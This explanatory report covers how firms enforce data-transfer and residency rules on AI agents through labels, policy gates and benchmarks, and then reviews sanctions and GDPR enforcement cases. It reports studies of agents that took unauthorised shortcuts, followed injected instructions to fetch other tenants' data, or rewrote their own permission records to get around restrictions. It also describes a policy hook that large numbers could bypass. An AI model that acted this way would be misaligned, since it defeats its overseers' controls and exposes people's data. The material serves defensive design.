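Combining a record that may go to {EU, UK, Japan} with a public web page leaves the allowed destinations unchanged, because the web page may go anywhere. Combining the same record with one that may go to {EU, Japan, US} leaves only {EU, Japan}.

Suppose the Munich firm's agent has to write to a customer about a refund. Her file may go to {EU, UK, Japan}, because the EU has adequacy decisions for the UK and Japan and the firm has no ground for sending it elsewhere. An Indian payment company took the original payment, and its record may stay only in {India}. The letter needs both:

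{EU, UK, Japan} ∩ {India} = ∅.

The result is the empty set, so the letter can't be sent to anyone, not even the customer in Munich, and the task stops. A careful system would stop earlier, because the company that runs the model also counts as a destination. No region setting lets one model read both records, since a model in Frankfurt isn't allowed to read the Indian record and a model in Mumbai isn't allowed to read the customer's file.

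The set of permitted tools can shrink under this rule but never grow, which is why long tasks suffer. If each source independently had a 90% chance of permitting a particular tool, text based on ten sources could go to that tool only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Researchers call the effect "label creep". Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated systems of different sizes and layouts to see how far better design could reduce it, in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. The number of components and how the designer distributed tools among them substantially affected how restrictions spread. Some features of the layout correlated strongly with the loss of usefulness (rank correlation up to 0.96).

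The rule is cautious because nobody can reliably tell which inputs influenced a sentence a model wrote. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information each source contributed. That may work for protecting secrets, but it fits transfer law badly, because a passport number is still personal data even if it is a tiny part of a long letter.

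A set of allowed countries also simplifies the law. The EU's adequacy decision for the US covers only certified companies, so a firm should list recipients instead of countries to apply EU law correctly. The label {India} omits the central bank's permission to process payments abroad for up to a day. The intersection rule also restricts outputs that the law doesn't, such as an anonymous total of last year's bookings.

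### Getting past an empty set

The travel firm could split the task between an agent in Munich that reads the customer's file and one in Mumbai that reads the payment record. This works easily only when neither part needs the other's data. The Mumbai agent has to report whether the payment went through, and because that answer comes from the Indian record, a strict tracker would keep it in India, so someone has to decide that it may leave. A narrow format makes that decision easier, because a lawyer can approve "paid" or "not paid" once but would have to read every free-text reply.

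*From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026) describes a compliance system subject to Canadian residency requirements. The main provider's service for reading images didn't meet them, so the system sends charts and figures to a model in Canada, which returns the contents as text. The Canadian model is weaker at general reasoning but good enough for this job.

FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), divides work between models rather than locations. It can store a tool's reply in a variable, so that the planning model sees and passes on only a name such as "payment_record". A separate model without tools answers questions about the contents. The planning model's context stays unrestricted until it opens the variable. Residency rules still require the separate model to run in a permitted place.

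Guda and colleagues describe a lender's agent that first extracted only the fields needed to check an applicant's identity. A redaction program then deleted personal details or replaced them with codes before anything reached the model. The lender placed the extraction and redaction programs inside the permitted area, which limited its residency duty to those two programs. But if the lender kept the key to the codes, the coded fields would still be personal data under the EDPB draft when held by a model provider working for the lender.

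Removing private details can also break the task. Li and Xu's program strips or blurs them in tool calls, for instance by changing a hospital's street address to "New York, NY" in a weather query. In a test of 20 tasks, 16 still produced equivalent results. The four failures were all map requests from which the program had removed the address.

Pattern matching alone found only 43.5% of direct identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers. Adding software that recognises names raised this to 73.9% and took about 26 milliseconds per call. There were false alarms on 4 of 20 harmless requests.

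Rules about named fields work better when software enforces them than when a prompt does. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, tested this on the exchange of trade documents such as customs declarations. When they only instructed the agent to protect certain fields, the protected values reached the model in all 105 cases. When software applied the same duty to the tool call, they reached it in none. But values outside the named fields still got through in all seven cases they tried, so a price typed into a remarks box could leak.

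Most trackers let a person approve a blocked action. Kolluri and colleagues also let a user vouch for a source, so that an email with ten tasks needs one approval instead of ten. For confidential data, their system asks the user about each call, because whether private information may go out depends too much on the situation for a blanket approval.

Frequent permission requests wear people down. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that users approve about 93% of the requests from its coding agent. Approval also can't create a legal ground for a transfer. If an employee in Munich clicks "allow" for a transfer that no adequacy decision, contract or exception covers, the software proceeds, but the transfer is still unlawful. A release screen for transfers would need to ask the user for the legal ground and record it.

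### What tracking costs in completed tasks

FLOWSH, a system built by Kim and colleagues, tracks data while an agent runs commands on a computer. It monitors the files a command opens and the servers it contacts, combines their labels, and stores the combined label with any file the command writes. A total calculated from 40 customer files and saved to a new file would therefore still carry the customer files' restrictions when another session opened it a week later.

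They ran it with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, such as managing email and calendars, and on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, with three attempts at each task. Kolluri and colleagues tested PRUDENTIA, which builds on FIDES and tells the planning model about the labels so that it can avoid forbidden steps. They used the AgentDojo benchmark, which covers banking, messaging, travel and office work, and the figures here are for the older model o3-mini.

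| Test | Can a person approve blocked actions? | Tasks completed without tracking | Tasks completed with tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks, Kim and colleagues | Yes | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Office tasks, Kim and colleagues | No | 94.1% | 58.8% |
| Terminal-Bench, Kim and colleagues | Yes | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Terminal-Bench, Kim and colleagues | No | 77.9% | 61.8% |
| AgentDojo, Kolluri and colleagues | No | 24.3% | 59.1% |

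Tracking appears to help in the last row because the two teams compared it with different untracked agents. Kim's untracked agent may do anything when nobody is there to ask. Kolluri's must ask before every consequential action, so it can do little without a person. A company that already requires approval for everything would gain from tracking, while a company that lets its agent run freely would see it complete fewer tasks.

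Tracking cut the number of approvals people had to give per completed task from 6.7 to 1.2 on the office tasks and from 9.7 to 0.4 on Terminal-Bench. The tracked agent took 17–34% longer and used 17–55% more tokens, the units of text providers usually charge for. In the office tests without a person, tracking also stopped all 40 attempts to hijack the agent through instructions hidden in emails and web pages, while every attempt succeeded against the unprotected agent.

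In one office task, an agent found a meeting date in an email that the invitees were not entitled to read. The date kept the email's access label, so the agent asked the user to confirm it instead of sending the invitation. Nobody was there to answer, and the task failed.

These figures probably understate how much residency rules would disrupt agents' work, because both systems aim mainly to stop hijacking. Kim and colleagues let confidential data go to any server as long as the agent has read only trusted material. Under that policy, a Munich agent that had read only the firm's own records could send a passport number to India. Their tracker completed all 15 runs on trusted confidential data without asking for approval. A firm enforcing transfer rules would have to check the destination in those runs, and would probably block some of them. Kim and colleagues also used an approver who refused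 every attack and allowed everything else, which real employees can't do reliably.

Labels also work only if the receiving software can read them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys systems that carry restrictions from one agent to the next or from parts of a web page to the agent's clicks, and all of them have this requirement. An ordinary translation tool receives a letter without its label, and so does the tool's supplier in India.

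### Guessing origin from the content

Text that users paste into a chat and old files usually have no label showing where they came from. Software can try to guess their origin from the content, and a language model may do so without being asked.

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested which country's rules chatbots assume when a question doesn't name a country. They asked seven American and Chinese models about 60 topics that depend on national law, such as unemployment insurance, in English and Mandarin and under three sets of instructions. They classified all 2,520 answers by hand. When told to give a single answer, the models assumed US rules in 74.5% of answers to English questions and China's rules in 53.3% of answers to Mandarin questions. Without that instruction, they often gave general answers or compared countries.

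An agent that has to pick one origin label faces the same problem as the models that had to give one answer. If it chose by language, it would label an English letter from Dublin as American. The study covers questions about law, not customer records, so its percentages don't carry over to labelling, but the mistake would be the same. It would mostly affect immigrants, foreign students and others who write in a language other than that of the country they live in.

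Suppose a support company in Texas answers letters for European and American clients. Only the European clients forbid the company to send personal data to India. Its AI agent guesses where each letter came from based on the text.

| Signal | False pass: the letter goes to India | False block: the letter stays |
|---|---|---|
| Language | An English letter to a bank in Dublin | A German letter to a bank in Texas |
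| Postcode | 10115 in Berlin, which the agent takes for New York | 10115 in New York, which it takes for Berlin |
| Identity number | A letter from a woman in Munich who quotes her Brazilian tax number | A letter with an American Social Security number that looks Dutch |

The frequency of the last error can be estimated. American Social Security numbers and Dutch citizen service numbers both have nine digits, but Dutch numbers must also pass a checksum, in which a weighted sum of the digits has to be divisible by 11. About one in 11 arbitrary numbers passes by chance, so an agent that treated every passing nine-digit number as Dutch would label about one in 11 American numbers as European. Even a correct match shows only which country issued the number, and the woman in Munich keeps her Brazilian tax number wherever she lives.

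Detectors also work best on the formats their makers designed them for. Li and Xu built theirs for American formats, so it may miss a foreign identity number and treat the letter as harmless. In this example the company doesn't need to guess, because the receiving mailbox shows which client the letter belongs to.

When data has no record of its origin, it is safer to restrict it by default. FLOWSH, for example, can treat an unlabelled file as readable only by the user. Guesses based on content can then add restrictions but never remove them. This design mistakenly allows less data through, but mistakenly blocks more.

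Who may change a label matters as much as the default. Lee and Lee tried 90 small edits to a data-sharing agreement. Six of them changed only a field's classification, not the policy's wording, and all six changed which requests the system authorised. A check that compared the old and new policy text flagged none of them. They conclude that an agent may draft a classification but a person must approve it before it takes effect. At the support company, a person would have to confirm that a letter is American before the agent could send it to India.

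## Checking each tool call before it runs

A label on a letter, or a note that a tool has a supplier in India, has no effect unless a program acts on it before the data leave. A company can try to make its agent respect limits on where data may go by writing the rule into the model's instructions, giving the agent a fixed list of tools, or placing a policy gate between the model and its tools. A policy gate is software outside the model that allows, changes or refuses each tool call before it runs.

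### Instructions, lists and gates

An instruction such as "never send customer data outside the EEA" is quick to add, but the model then has to work out where each tool's operator is, usually from a name and a description, and follow the instruction every time. In April 2026 Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reported an internal test with 60 prompts, 45 of them designed to provoke a violation. With only safety instructions in the prompt, the violation rate was 26.67%. Microsoft published the figure while introducing its own gate, so it had an interest in showing that instructions fail.

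Five of the 20 everyday requests in Li and Xu's test led models to overshare even when the prompt told them to protect privacy. The five included a search about bankruptcy and a request for directions from home to a rehabilitation clinic. In requests like these, the sensitive detail is most of the question, so the model can't easily leave it out.

In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) compared instructions with filtering outside the model. The test used 507 tools modelled on real services such as the payments company Stripe. Its 200 tasks tested whether an agent allowed to use one kind of tool could be lured into using another. In one, an agent allowed to use only analytics tools received a message from someone who claimed to be the chief financial officer and demanded an urgent refund. The model was shown 71 to 182 tools and had to pick one.

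| Model | All tools shown, no rule given | All tools shown, permitted ones listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed before the model gets the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The figures are the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool. Lee and Lee cite the first column as the result of prompt-only control, but the models had no instructions in that condition. The middle column measures prompting. The zeros follow from the design, because the model isn't offered forbidden tools, and the filter checks the name again when a tool is called in case the model invents one.

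A current agent on ordinary work would probably do much better than the middle column shows, because the models tested are small or old by the standards of late 2026, every task was a trap, and the models couldn't decline. But a company couldn't have predicted the 4% to 37% spread from the models' general ability, so it would have to test whichever model it uses.

Filtering also changed how well the models handled permitted requests. Uppala gave them 140 such requests and let them decline. Compared with putting the list in the prompt, filtering raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. The filter never refused a permitted call, so the differences came from how each model reacted to a shorter list.

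A fixed list of tools determines only which tools an agent may use, but transfer rules also depend on what data the agent sends. The Munich firm can safely use its translation tool on a public railway timetable, but using it on a passport is a problem. In Lee and Lee's trials with live models, agents leaked protected data in 56 of 219 adversarial trials when the rules were only in the prompt, and in 54 when software filtered the tool list. Filtering made almost no difference, probably because the agents needed the tool and the leak came from the data they sent to it.

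A gate can base its decision on both the tool and the data, so it can let an agent read a file but stop it from sending the file on. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a design in which the gate also receives a record of who delegated the task and whether the instruction came from that person or from a document the agent had read.

### The steps of a gate

A gate for transfer and residency rules could work like this:

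1. **Read the arguments.** The gate holds the call and reads the tool's name, every argument, any attached file and the address to which the call will go.
2. **Collect the labels.** It takes the origin labels of the text behind the call, which list the permitted recipients. If a piece of text has no label, the gate records "unknown".
3. **Resolve the recipient.** It finds the tool in a register that people at the company maintain. The entry names the contracting company, its owner, the places of processing and the suppliers, with the date on which someone last checked them.
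4. **Look up the rule.** For each label, it searches for a prohibition or a recorded legal ground that covers this kind of data and this recipient. If the rules disagree, the strictest applies.
5. **Decide.** It allows the call, strips fields from it, asks a person or refuses. After stripping, it starts again from the first step with the new arguments. A refusal includes a reason that the agent can use.
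6. **Log the evidence.** It records the decision and what it relied on, including for calls that never ran.

Suppose the Munich agent has to ask the inn in Japan for one more night, and calls the translation tool with its customer's whole file. The gate removes the name, passport number and itinerary, which a translator doesn't need, and checks the sentence that remains. That sentence is probably still personal data under the EDPB's draft on anonymisation. The register lists the tool's supplier as being in India and lists no legal ground for sending personal data there, so the gate blocks the call and returns the name of an approved translation tool in Germany.

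The agent tries that tool, and the gate allows the call. When the agent emails the inn, the gate allows the guest's name and date because the EU has an adequacy decision for Japan. It removes the passport number, which the request doesn't need. The log then shows one refusal and two permitted calls, with the reason for each.

Li and Xu's program strips unnecessary details from tool calls. It scores each detail by multiplying its sensitivity, from 1 to 4, by the exposure, which ranges from 0.2 for a tool on the user's device to 1.0 for an outside company without a contract. A weather request that contains a cancer hospital's name (4), street address (3) and postcode (3) scores 10, and replacing all three with "New York, NY" lowers the score to 0. On 307 calls by three models, the program reduced the total score by 81.2–92.0%. The score doesn't depend on the country, however, so a contracted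 tool in Frankfurt and one in Mumbai would have the same exposure.

**Counting across calls.** Some rules can't be applied by checking each call in isolation. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes a gate that records, for each task, the highest data sensitivity so far, whether a person has approved anything and the number of steps. Such a gate could tighten its rules after the agent opens a medical file. Applying the American and Chinese limits on bulk data would need a counter shared by all of a company's agents. As of April 2026, Microsoft's gate judged each call separately.

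**Keeping rules current.** A fast gate may store its answers for a few seconds to avoid looking up the same rule repeatedly. Lee and Lee tested the effect of this by withdrawing a data-sharing agreement while requests were running. The gate still allowed 99 requests when it stored answers for five seconds, and 591 when it stored them for 30 seconds. After a ruling like *Schrems II*, which took effect at once, a delay of seconds would matter little compared with the days a person might take to update the rules.

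Guda and colleagues report that the lender whose agents checked applicants' identity logged tool calls, but nobody could match the logs to the customers' cases. The agents had also followed an out-of-date policy in the lender's document store, so they demanded extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. A useful log entry therefore includes the case number, the version of the rule, the register entry and its date, the decision and the name of anyone who approved it. It needn't contain the passport number, and keeping a full copy of the call's arguments in a log abroad could itself be a data transfer.

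### Where the check sits

Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, tested a system that can check an agent's actions at four points. All four query the same policy service, but each receives different information. The last column applies Shaw's descriptions to a transfer rule.

| Place | What it receives | What a transfer rule would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper around each tool, inside the agent's own program | Every argument and the tool's definition | The network address to which the data go |
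| Gateway in front of an MCP server | The tool's name and arguments | What the server passes on to its suppliers |
| Proxy on the network path | The destination, and the main fields of the request | The tool's definition, and on whose behalf the agent acts |
| Hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call | The tool's name and input, as the coding agent reports them | What a permitted command does after it starts |

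A company would often need more than one of these. For instance, the wrapper could check labels and arguments while the proxy catches a redirect to an unapproved domain. An agent blocked on one route may try another, so the company needs a check on every route by which data can leave.

Shaw sent the system's own test cases and 1,360 generated ones through all four places. Wherever two places could handle the same case, they gave the same decision, with one exception. When an argument contained a whole number of 2⁵³ or more (about nine quadrillion), the hook failed to convert it and never contacted the policy service. If the operator had set the system to refuse calls on errors, the hook refused the call but recorded no decision. Under the default setting, the hook did not stop the call and only increased a counter of missing evidence, so a number that large in a field unrelated to location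 could get a call past every transfer rule.

The defect appeared in five of the 1,360 generated cases and in none of the handwritten ones. Shaw both built and tested the system, and the results may not carry over to other products. The median time per check on a laptop was 39.5 to 91.8 milliseconds, depending on the place, which is short compared with the time a model takes to write the call.

### Taking the choice away from the model

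Checking a tool call's argument gives weaker protection when the model chose the argument. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in software that serves many separate customers, called tenants, such as hotels. A tool for listing reservations would usually take a hotel's number as an argument and check that the user may see that hotel. Suppose a manager runs six hotels and asks about one. If the agent reads an email containing an instruction to fetch bookings for another of the manager's hotels, and the agent follows it, the check passes and the tool returns the data.

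The team ran 373 trials with eight model configurations. In 41 of them, the agent had a plausible pretext to request a tenant outside its task. It did so in 26, and the service returned the data every time, although the service's check worked as designed. When the team removed the tenant argument and took the tenant from the user's login, the agent had no way to express the request. In 12 of 56 trials, the agent still got around this by rewriting the record that held its own permissions.

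An MCP tool that takes a "region" argument likewise lets the model decide where a query runs. If the company may use both its German and its American region, a check of the argument will accept either, even for records that must stay in Germany. It is safer to remove the argument and let software set the region from the record's label. The agent must also be unable to change the register or the rules, or it could approve its own recipient.

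### Wrong labels

A gate with perfect rules can still make the wrong decision if it misclassifies the data. In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) built a monitor that forwards, redacts or blocks an agent's tool calls and messages. It covers four GDPR duties: consent, sticking to a declared purpose, collecting no more data than necessary, and erasure. It has no rule on data transfers but, like a transfer gate, it depends on how the data is labelled.

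The team tested the monitor on four agents, for shopping, air travel, health care and opening bank accounts, using 400 dialogues per agent meant to provoke violations. The model, GPT-4o mini, was instructed to do whatever the user asked. With correct labels, the monitor stopped every violation and blocked no harmless dialogue, which mainly confirms that its rules were consistent. The team then corrupted the labels at random.

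| Share of labels damaged | Violations missed when labels were deleted | Harmless dialogues blocked when labels were added |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | Up to 12% | Up to 16% |
| 25% | Up to 33% | Up to 24% |
| 50% | Up to 60% | Up to 54% |

The purpose rule missed nothing at any level of damage because it relied on a table that assigns each tool a purpose in advance, not on what the monitor found in the text. A transfer gate likewise can use register entries or origins that software guesses from the text. A register entry stays correct however the agent words its message, but a guessed origin is as fragile as the labels in this test.

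A cruder filter ignored context and blocked any call with a sensitive field, such as a date of birth or an identity number. It stopped 98–100% of the legitimate requests to the bank's agent, which can't open an account without those fields.

### When the answer is "unknown"

A gate will often lack a fact it needs. The register may have no entry for a new tool, two sources may disagree about its owner, or the policy service may be down. The software then follows a default that someone set earlier, perhaps without thinking about data transfers. Li and Xu's program blocks the call by default but can also forward it, with or without asking the user to confirm. Shaw's system lets the call through by default and raises an alert. Blocking is the better default for personal data, because wrongly allowing a call is harder to undo than wrongly blocking one.

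Refusing also has a cost, and a simple calculation shows when it is worth paying. Let *p* be the probability that a movement of data is forbidden, *C*_block the cost of stopping a permitted one and *C*_pass the cost of letting a forbidden one through. Refusing costs (1 − *p*) × *C*_block on average, and allowing costs *p* × *C*_pass. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *C*_block / (*C*_block + *C*_pass).

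Suppose a wrongly blocked call costs €20 in employee time to finish the job by hand, and a forbidden transfer costs €2,000 for the investigation, the letter to the customer and a share of any fine. The firm should then refuse any call with more than about a 1% chance (20 / 2,020) of being forbidden.

At that threshold, most refusals are mistakes. If 100 calls each have a 2% chance of being forbidden, refusing them all costs 98 × €20 = €1,960, while allowing them all costs 2 × €2,000 = €4,000. Refusing is cheaper even though 98 of the 100 refusals are wrong. These errors add to the mistaken blocks that low base rates cause in location checks. Few of the usual signals can reduce doubt about a recipient below 1%, so a gate that relied on them would refuse almost every call that nobody had approved in advance.

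The threshold also depends on who bears the costs. If the customer bears €18 of the €20 in lost time, the firm's own threshold falls to 0.1%. A firm that expects a regulator to discover only one forbidden transfer in 100 might count the cost of each as €20 instead of €2,000, and would then allow any transfer with less than a 50% chance of being forbidden. Under either calculation, a transfer without a legal ground is still unlawful, even if the firm had put the risk at half a percent. The formula can therefore help when the facts are uncertain, but it can't excuse a known breach.

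**Asking a person.** A €2 review looks cheap next to these sums. The table gives the average cost per call, first with a reviewer who is always right, then with one who approves every permitted call but catches only half of the forbidden ones.

| Chance that the call is forbidden | Allow | Refuse | Ask a perfect reviewer | Ask a reviewer who catches half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | €1.00 | €19.99 | €2.00 | €2.50 |
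| 0.5% | €10.00 | €19.90 | €2.00 | €7.00 |
| 2% | €40.00 | €19.60 | €2.00 | €22.00 |
| 50% | €1,000.00 | €10.00 | €2.00 | €502.00 |

With a perfect reviewer, asking for approval has the lowest expected loss for any chance between 0.1% and 90%. With the other reviewer, the range shrinks to between 0.2% and about 1.8%. The second reviewer is more realistic, since people who see many approval screens tend to click "allow".

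It is better to ask whoever maintains the register, once per tool, because they can look into the tool's suppliers. If agents call an unlisted tool 300 times a month and the gate refuses each call, the refusals could cost up to €6,000 a month by the same assumptions, far more than an hour or two of a lawyer's time. In the meantime, the gate can suggest a listed alternative, or allow the call if the agent can do the job using only public information.

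### Errors over a whole task

Errors add up over many calls for a gate as they do for a location check. If it judges each call correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 20 calls is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

If a gate is right 99% of the time on each tool call and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error over 50 calls is about 39%. To keep that chance below 1% over 20 calls, the gate would have to be right about 99.95% of the time on each call.

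Real errors cluster by tool, however. In the extreme case, a task's 20 decisions are either all right or all wrong, and only 1% of tasks go wrong. In 1,000 tasks, that makes 200 wrong decisions in 10 tasks. Independent errors would produce the same 200 wrong decisions, but spread over about 182 tasks. Clustered errors are easier to repair, since correcting one entry in the register could fix a whole group of them.

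The firm will notice false blocks more readily than false passes, because a false block stops the task and the employee complains, while a false pass lets the booking go through and nothing looks wrong. If the people who run the gate respond mainly to complaints, they will loosen its rules over time, even if the rules were too strict for only a few tools. Checking a random sample of permitted calls would give them evidence about false passes.

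### What the benchmarks measure

Most security tests of agents involve an attacker, but an agent can also exceed its authority without one. Cao, Zeng and colleagues call this "authorization drift" in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026). In their example, a user asks for a follow-up email, and the agent searches private sales records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. Their benchmark has 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that goes beyond what the user authorised. They tested 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several from the Qwen and Llama families.

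The more capable models overstepped more. Those that completed at least 90% of the tasks did something unauthorised in 43–61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task in 92% of its runs, but did so without overstepping in only 40%. Llama 4 Maverick was the only model that overstepped in fewer than 10% of runs, and it completed the task in only 27%. The models could have avoided most of this overstepping, because for 86.18% of the tasks at least one run succeeded without it.

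Making the agent write a plan first cut the rate for one Qwen model from 61% to 8%, but the share of its compliant runs that finished the job fell from 94% to 23%.

These rates don't estimate everyday behaviour, because the team's automatic check passed a task only if the two models used to try it out took a forbidden shortcut in at least two of eight attempts. When a person examined 20 of the finished tasks, 12 met all five of the team's quality criteria. The models are also older than the best models of late 2026.

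Cao and colleagues then had a language model match each forbidden shortcut to laws of the EU, mainland China, Singapore and Hong Kong. It found a relevant provision for 2,525 of the 3,911 shortcuts. A shortcut could fall into more than one category.

| Type of rule | Shortcuts that raise it |
|---|---|
| Collecting no more data than necessary | 1,104 |
| Disclosure to third parties | 534 |
| Using data only for the stated purpose | 420 |
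| Limits on how long to keep data | 365 |
| Cross-border transfer | 1 |

The single cross-border case is weak evidence of how often agents break transfer rules, because the designers varied which data, tools, scope and time the user had authorised, but not where the recipient was. Some of the 534 disclosures to third parties would also have been transfers if the third party had been abroad.

Other tests leave the same gap. A joint evaluation by the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) gave agents 12 realistic tasks without an attacker and looked for five kinds of data leak, such as ignoring who would read a message, but none of the five concerns location. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) checks the arguments of tool calls against EU law in six legal fields, but it doesn't follow a chain of calls, and the recipient in a third country is often further along the chain. *Evaluating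 Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis* (2026) covers finance, health care and connected devices. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) includes transfers under the GDPR, such as WhatsApp's to the United States, but as written cases to classify, not as actions an agent takes.

No published benchmark yet appears to measure directly whether agents comply with residency or transfer rules. Lee and Lee also found none for agents' access to data under an agreement, and had to build their own comparisons. A useful benchmark would need invented tools whose owners, suppliers and places of processing the designers have fixed in advance. Some signals would need to be misleading, such as a .eu address on a tool that sends data to India for processing. Lawyers would have to decide the right answer for each call beforehand. The score would have to count false passes and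 false blocks separately, along with the share of tasks completed, because an agent could avoid every unlawful transfer by refusing every call.

A firm can run a small version of this test itself. Shaw's system has an "observe" mode, in which the gate records what it would have decided but lets every call proceed. This would allow forbidden transfers if the firm used real customer data, so it could use invented customer files instead. It could then compare the gate's log with its lawyers' answers before using the gate on real data.

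## Who answers when the stand-in is wrong

A gate that a firm has tested carefully will still let some forbidden transfers through and block some lawful ones. The firm's liability for these errors depends on how the relevant law treats honest mistakes. Two American regimes treat them in opposite ways, and the GDPR treats them differently depending on the duty.

### How three laws treat an honest mistake

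US sanctions law imposes strict liability in civil cases, so the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, can penalise an American company for serving a customer in Iran even if the company had no way to know where the customer was. Knowledge and intent make a case worse, but the risk consultancy K2 Integrity notes that neither is required.

The Justice Department's data security rule is more lenient because it applies only to people who knew or reasonably should have known the facts. A US company that investigated a buyer properly and was deceived has not broken the rule.

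The GDPR requires organisations to take appropriate measures and to be able to prove that they did. After hackers stole the data of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that the theft alone didn't prove that the agency's security was inadequate, but that the agency had to prove it was adequate. The transfer rules are stricter, because a transfer without a legal ground is unlawful however careful the exporter was. Care still matters when a regulator considers a fine, because the court allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches. That bar is low, since a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, whether or not it realised this.

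| Law | Does a reasonable mistake break the rule? | What the firm's care affects |
|---|---|---|
| US sanctions | Yes | The size of the penalty |
| US data security rule | No | Whether there is a violation |
| GDPR, security of data | No, if the firm can prove its measures were appropriate | Whether there is a violation |
| GDPR, transfers | Yes | Whether the regulator can impose a fine, and how large |

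### BitPay and TradeStation

BitPay, a payment company in Atlanta, lets shops accept digital currency. Between 2013 and 2018 it processed 2,102 payments from buyers who appeared to be in Crimea, Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Sudan and Syria. According to OFAC (2021), BitPay had checked the shops against its sanctions list and made sure they weren't in those places. But it didn't screen the shops' customers, even though it sometimes received their names, addresses and phone numbers, and from November 2017 their IP addresses.

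The payments came to about $129,000, or $61 each on average, and BitPay paid $507,375 to settle. The settlement was larger than the payments because of how OFAC calculates penalties. In an ordinary case that a company doesn't report itself, OFAC starts from a schedule that sets $1,000 for any transaction below that value. This gave BitPay a starting figure of $2,255,000, which OFAC reduced because BitPay was small, had trained its staff and had cooperated. Agents make many small calls, so this method could lead to large penalties. For three hundred forbidden sales of a few dollars each, the starting figure would be $300,000.

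The law firm Dechert, in *OFAC Action Against BitPay, Inc. Demonstrates Focus on Digital Currency Industry*, accepts that IP addresses can mislead but concludes that OFAC expects companies to use the ones they have. K2 Integrity reads the BitPay settlement as showing that a company can have "reason to know" because of location data it holds. If the Justice Department reasoned the same way under the data security rule, a company that made an innocent mistake could be in violation because it held IP address logs it had never read.

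OFAC also credited BitPay with improvements it made afterwards. BitPay began to block IP addresses from four countries, check the endings of buyers' email addresses, and require a photo ID and a selfie for payments of $3,000 or more. OFAC counted the email check among these improvements even though an email ending is a weak signal of location.

TradeStation, a Florida brokerage, did check IP addresses, with two separate systems. OFAC (2026) describes how both failed:

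1. In April 2018 TradeStation introduced new software for its mobile app. The login check then began to read the address of the company's own server in the United States instead of the user's, so every mobile user passed.
2. In June 2021 an employee turned off the firewall that blocked sanctioned countries, in order to install an update, and forgot to turn it back on.
3. That autumn, TradeStation let its subscription to daily alerts about blocked logins expire, and dropped a testing tool that had never worked properly. The tool simulated visits from sanctioned countries, but the company's internet and cloud providers had been stopping them before they arrived.

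For almost a year, TradeStation customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea could trade by phone. They made 481 trades worth $4.4 million, which earned the company less than $2,000. TradeStation reported itself and paid $1,110,661, about a quarter of the value of the trades.

The login check failed the same way location checks fail for hosted agents. OFAC also criticised TradeStation for ignoring the fact that the daily alerts had stopped, and warned against a "set it and forget it" approach. It had sent TradeStation a cautionary letter in 2021 about its geo-blocking.

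The size of a penalty doesn't closely match how careful the company was. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the currency exchange ShapeShift, which had no sanctions programme, paid $750,000 over transactions worth more than $12.5 million, a smaller share of the transaction value than TradeStation paid. DLA Piper also describes a case in which customer support staff repeatedly recommended VPNs to get around geo-blocking, which contributed to 12 violations that OFAC classed as egregious. An AI support agent that gave customers the same advice would expose its operator to the same charge.

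### Uber and the drivers' own phones

BitPay and TradeStation were wrong about where people were. Uber always knew where its drivers' data were, but disagreed with the Dutch data protection authority about whether sending the data there counted as a transfer.

Drivers in Europe sign a contract with Uber B.V. in Amsterdam. The driver app sends their data to servers that the parent company, Uber Technologies, runs in the United States. The data include locations, photos and identity documents, and in some countries health information and criminal records. The two companies decide together how to use the data. The French human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained on behalf of 172 drivers, and the Dutch data protection authority took the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

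Until August 2021 the two Uber companies had standard contractual clauses. They deleted them after the European Commission issued new clauses and indicated that these were not for importers already subject to the GDPR, as Uber Technologies was. Uber then had no recognised safeguard until Uber Technologies certified under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework on 27 November 2023. On 22 July 2024 the Dutch authority fined the companies €290 million and rejected each of Uber's main arguments (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot oplegging bestuurlijke boete*, 2024).

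| Uber's argument | The authority's answer |
|---|---|
| The GDPR already binds the American parent, so the transfer rules would only duplicate it | The GDPR is hard to enforce in the United States, and the courts and regulators that support it in Europe have no power there |
| Drivers send the data themselves, and a driver can't be an exporter | Uber B.V. is the exporter, because Uber sets the terms and the app is its tool for sending the data |
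| The GDPR doesn't define "transfer", and the EDPB settled its criteria only in February 2023 | The GDPR's text, court rulings and other regulators' decisions had made the duty foreseeable |
| No suitable clauses existed | The Commission had said it was preparing some, so Uber could not conclude that it needed none |

Uber also relied on the GDPR's exceptions for contracts, but the authority found the transfers "systematic, repetitive, and continuous" and not strictly necessary (Library of Congress, *Netherlands*, 2024). On that view, a travel firm may find the contract exception harder to use if its agent sends guests' details to the same foreign hotel every day than if it does so once.

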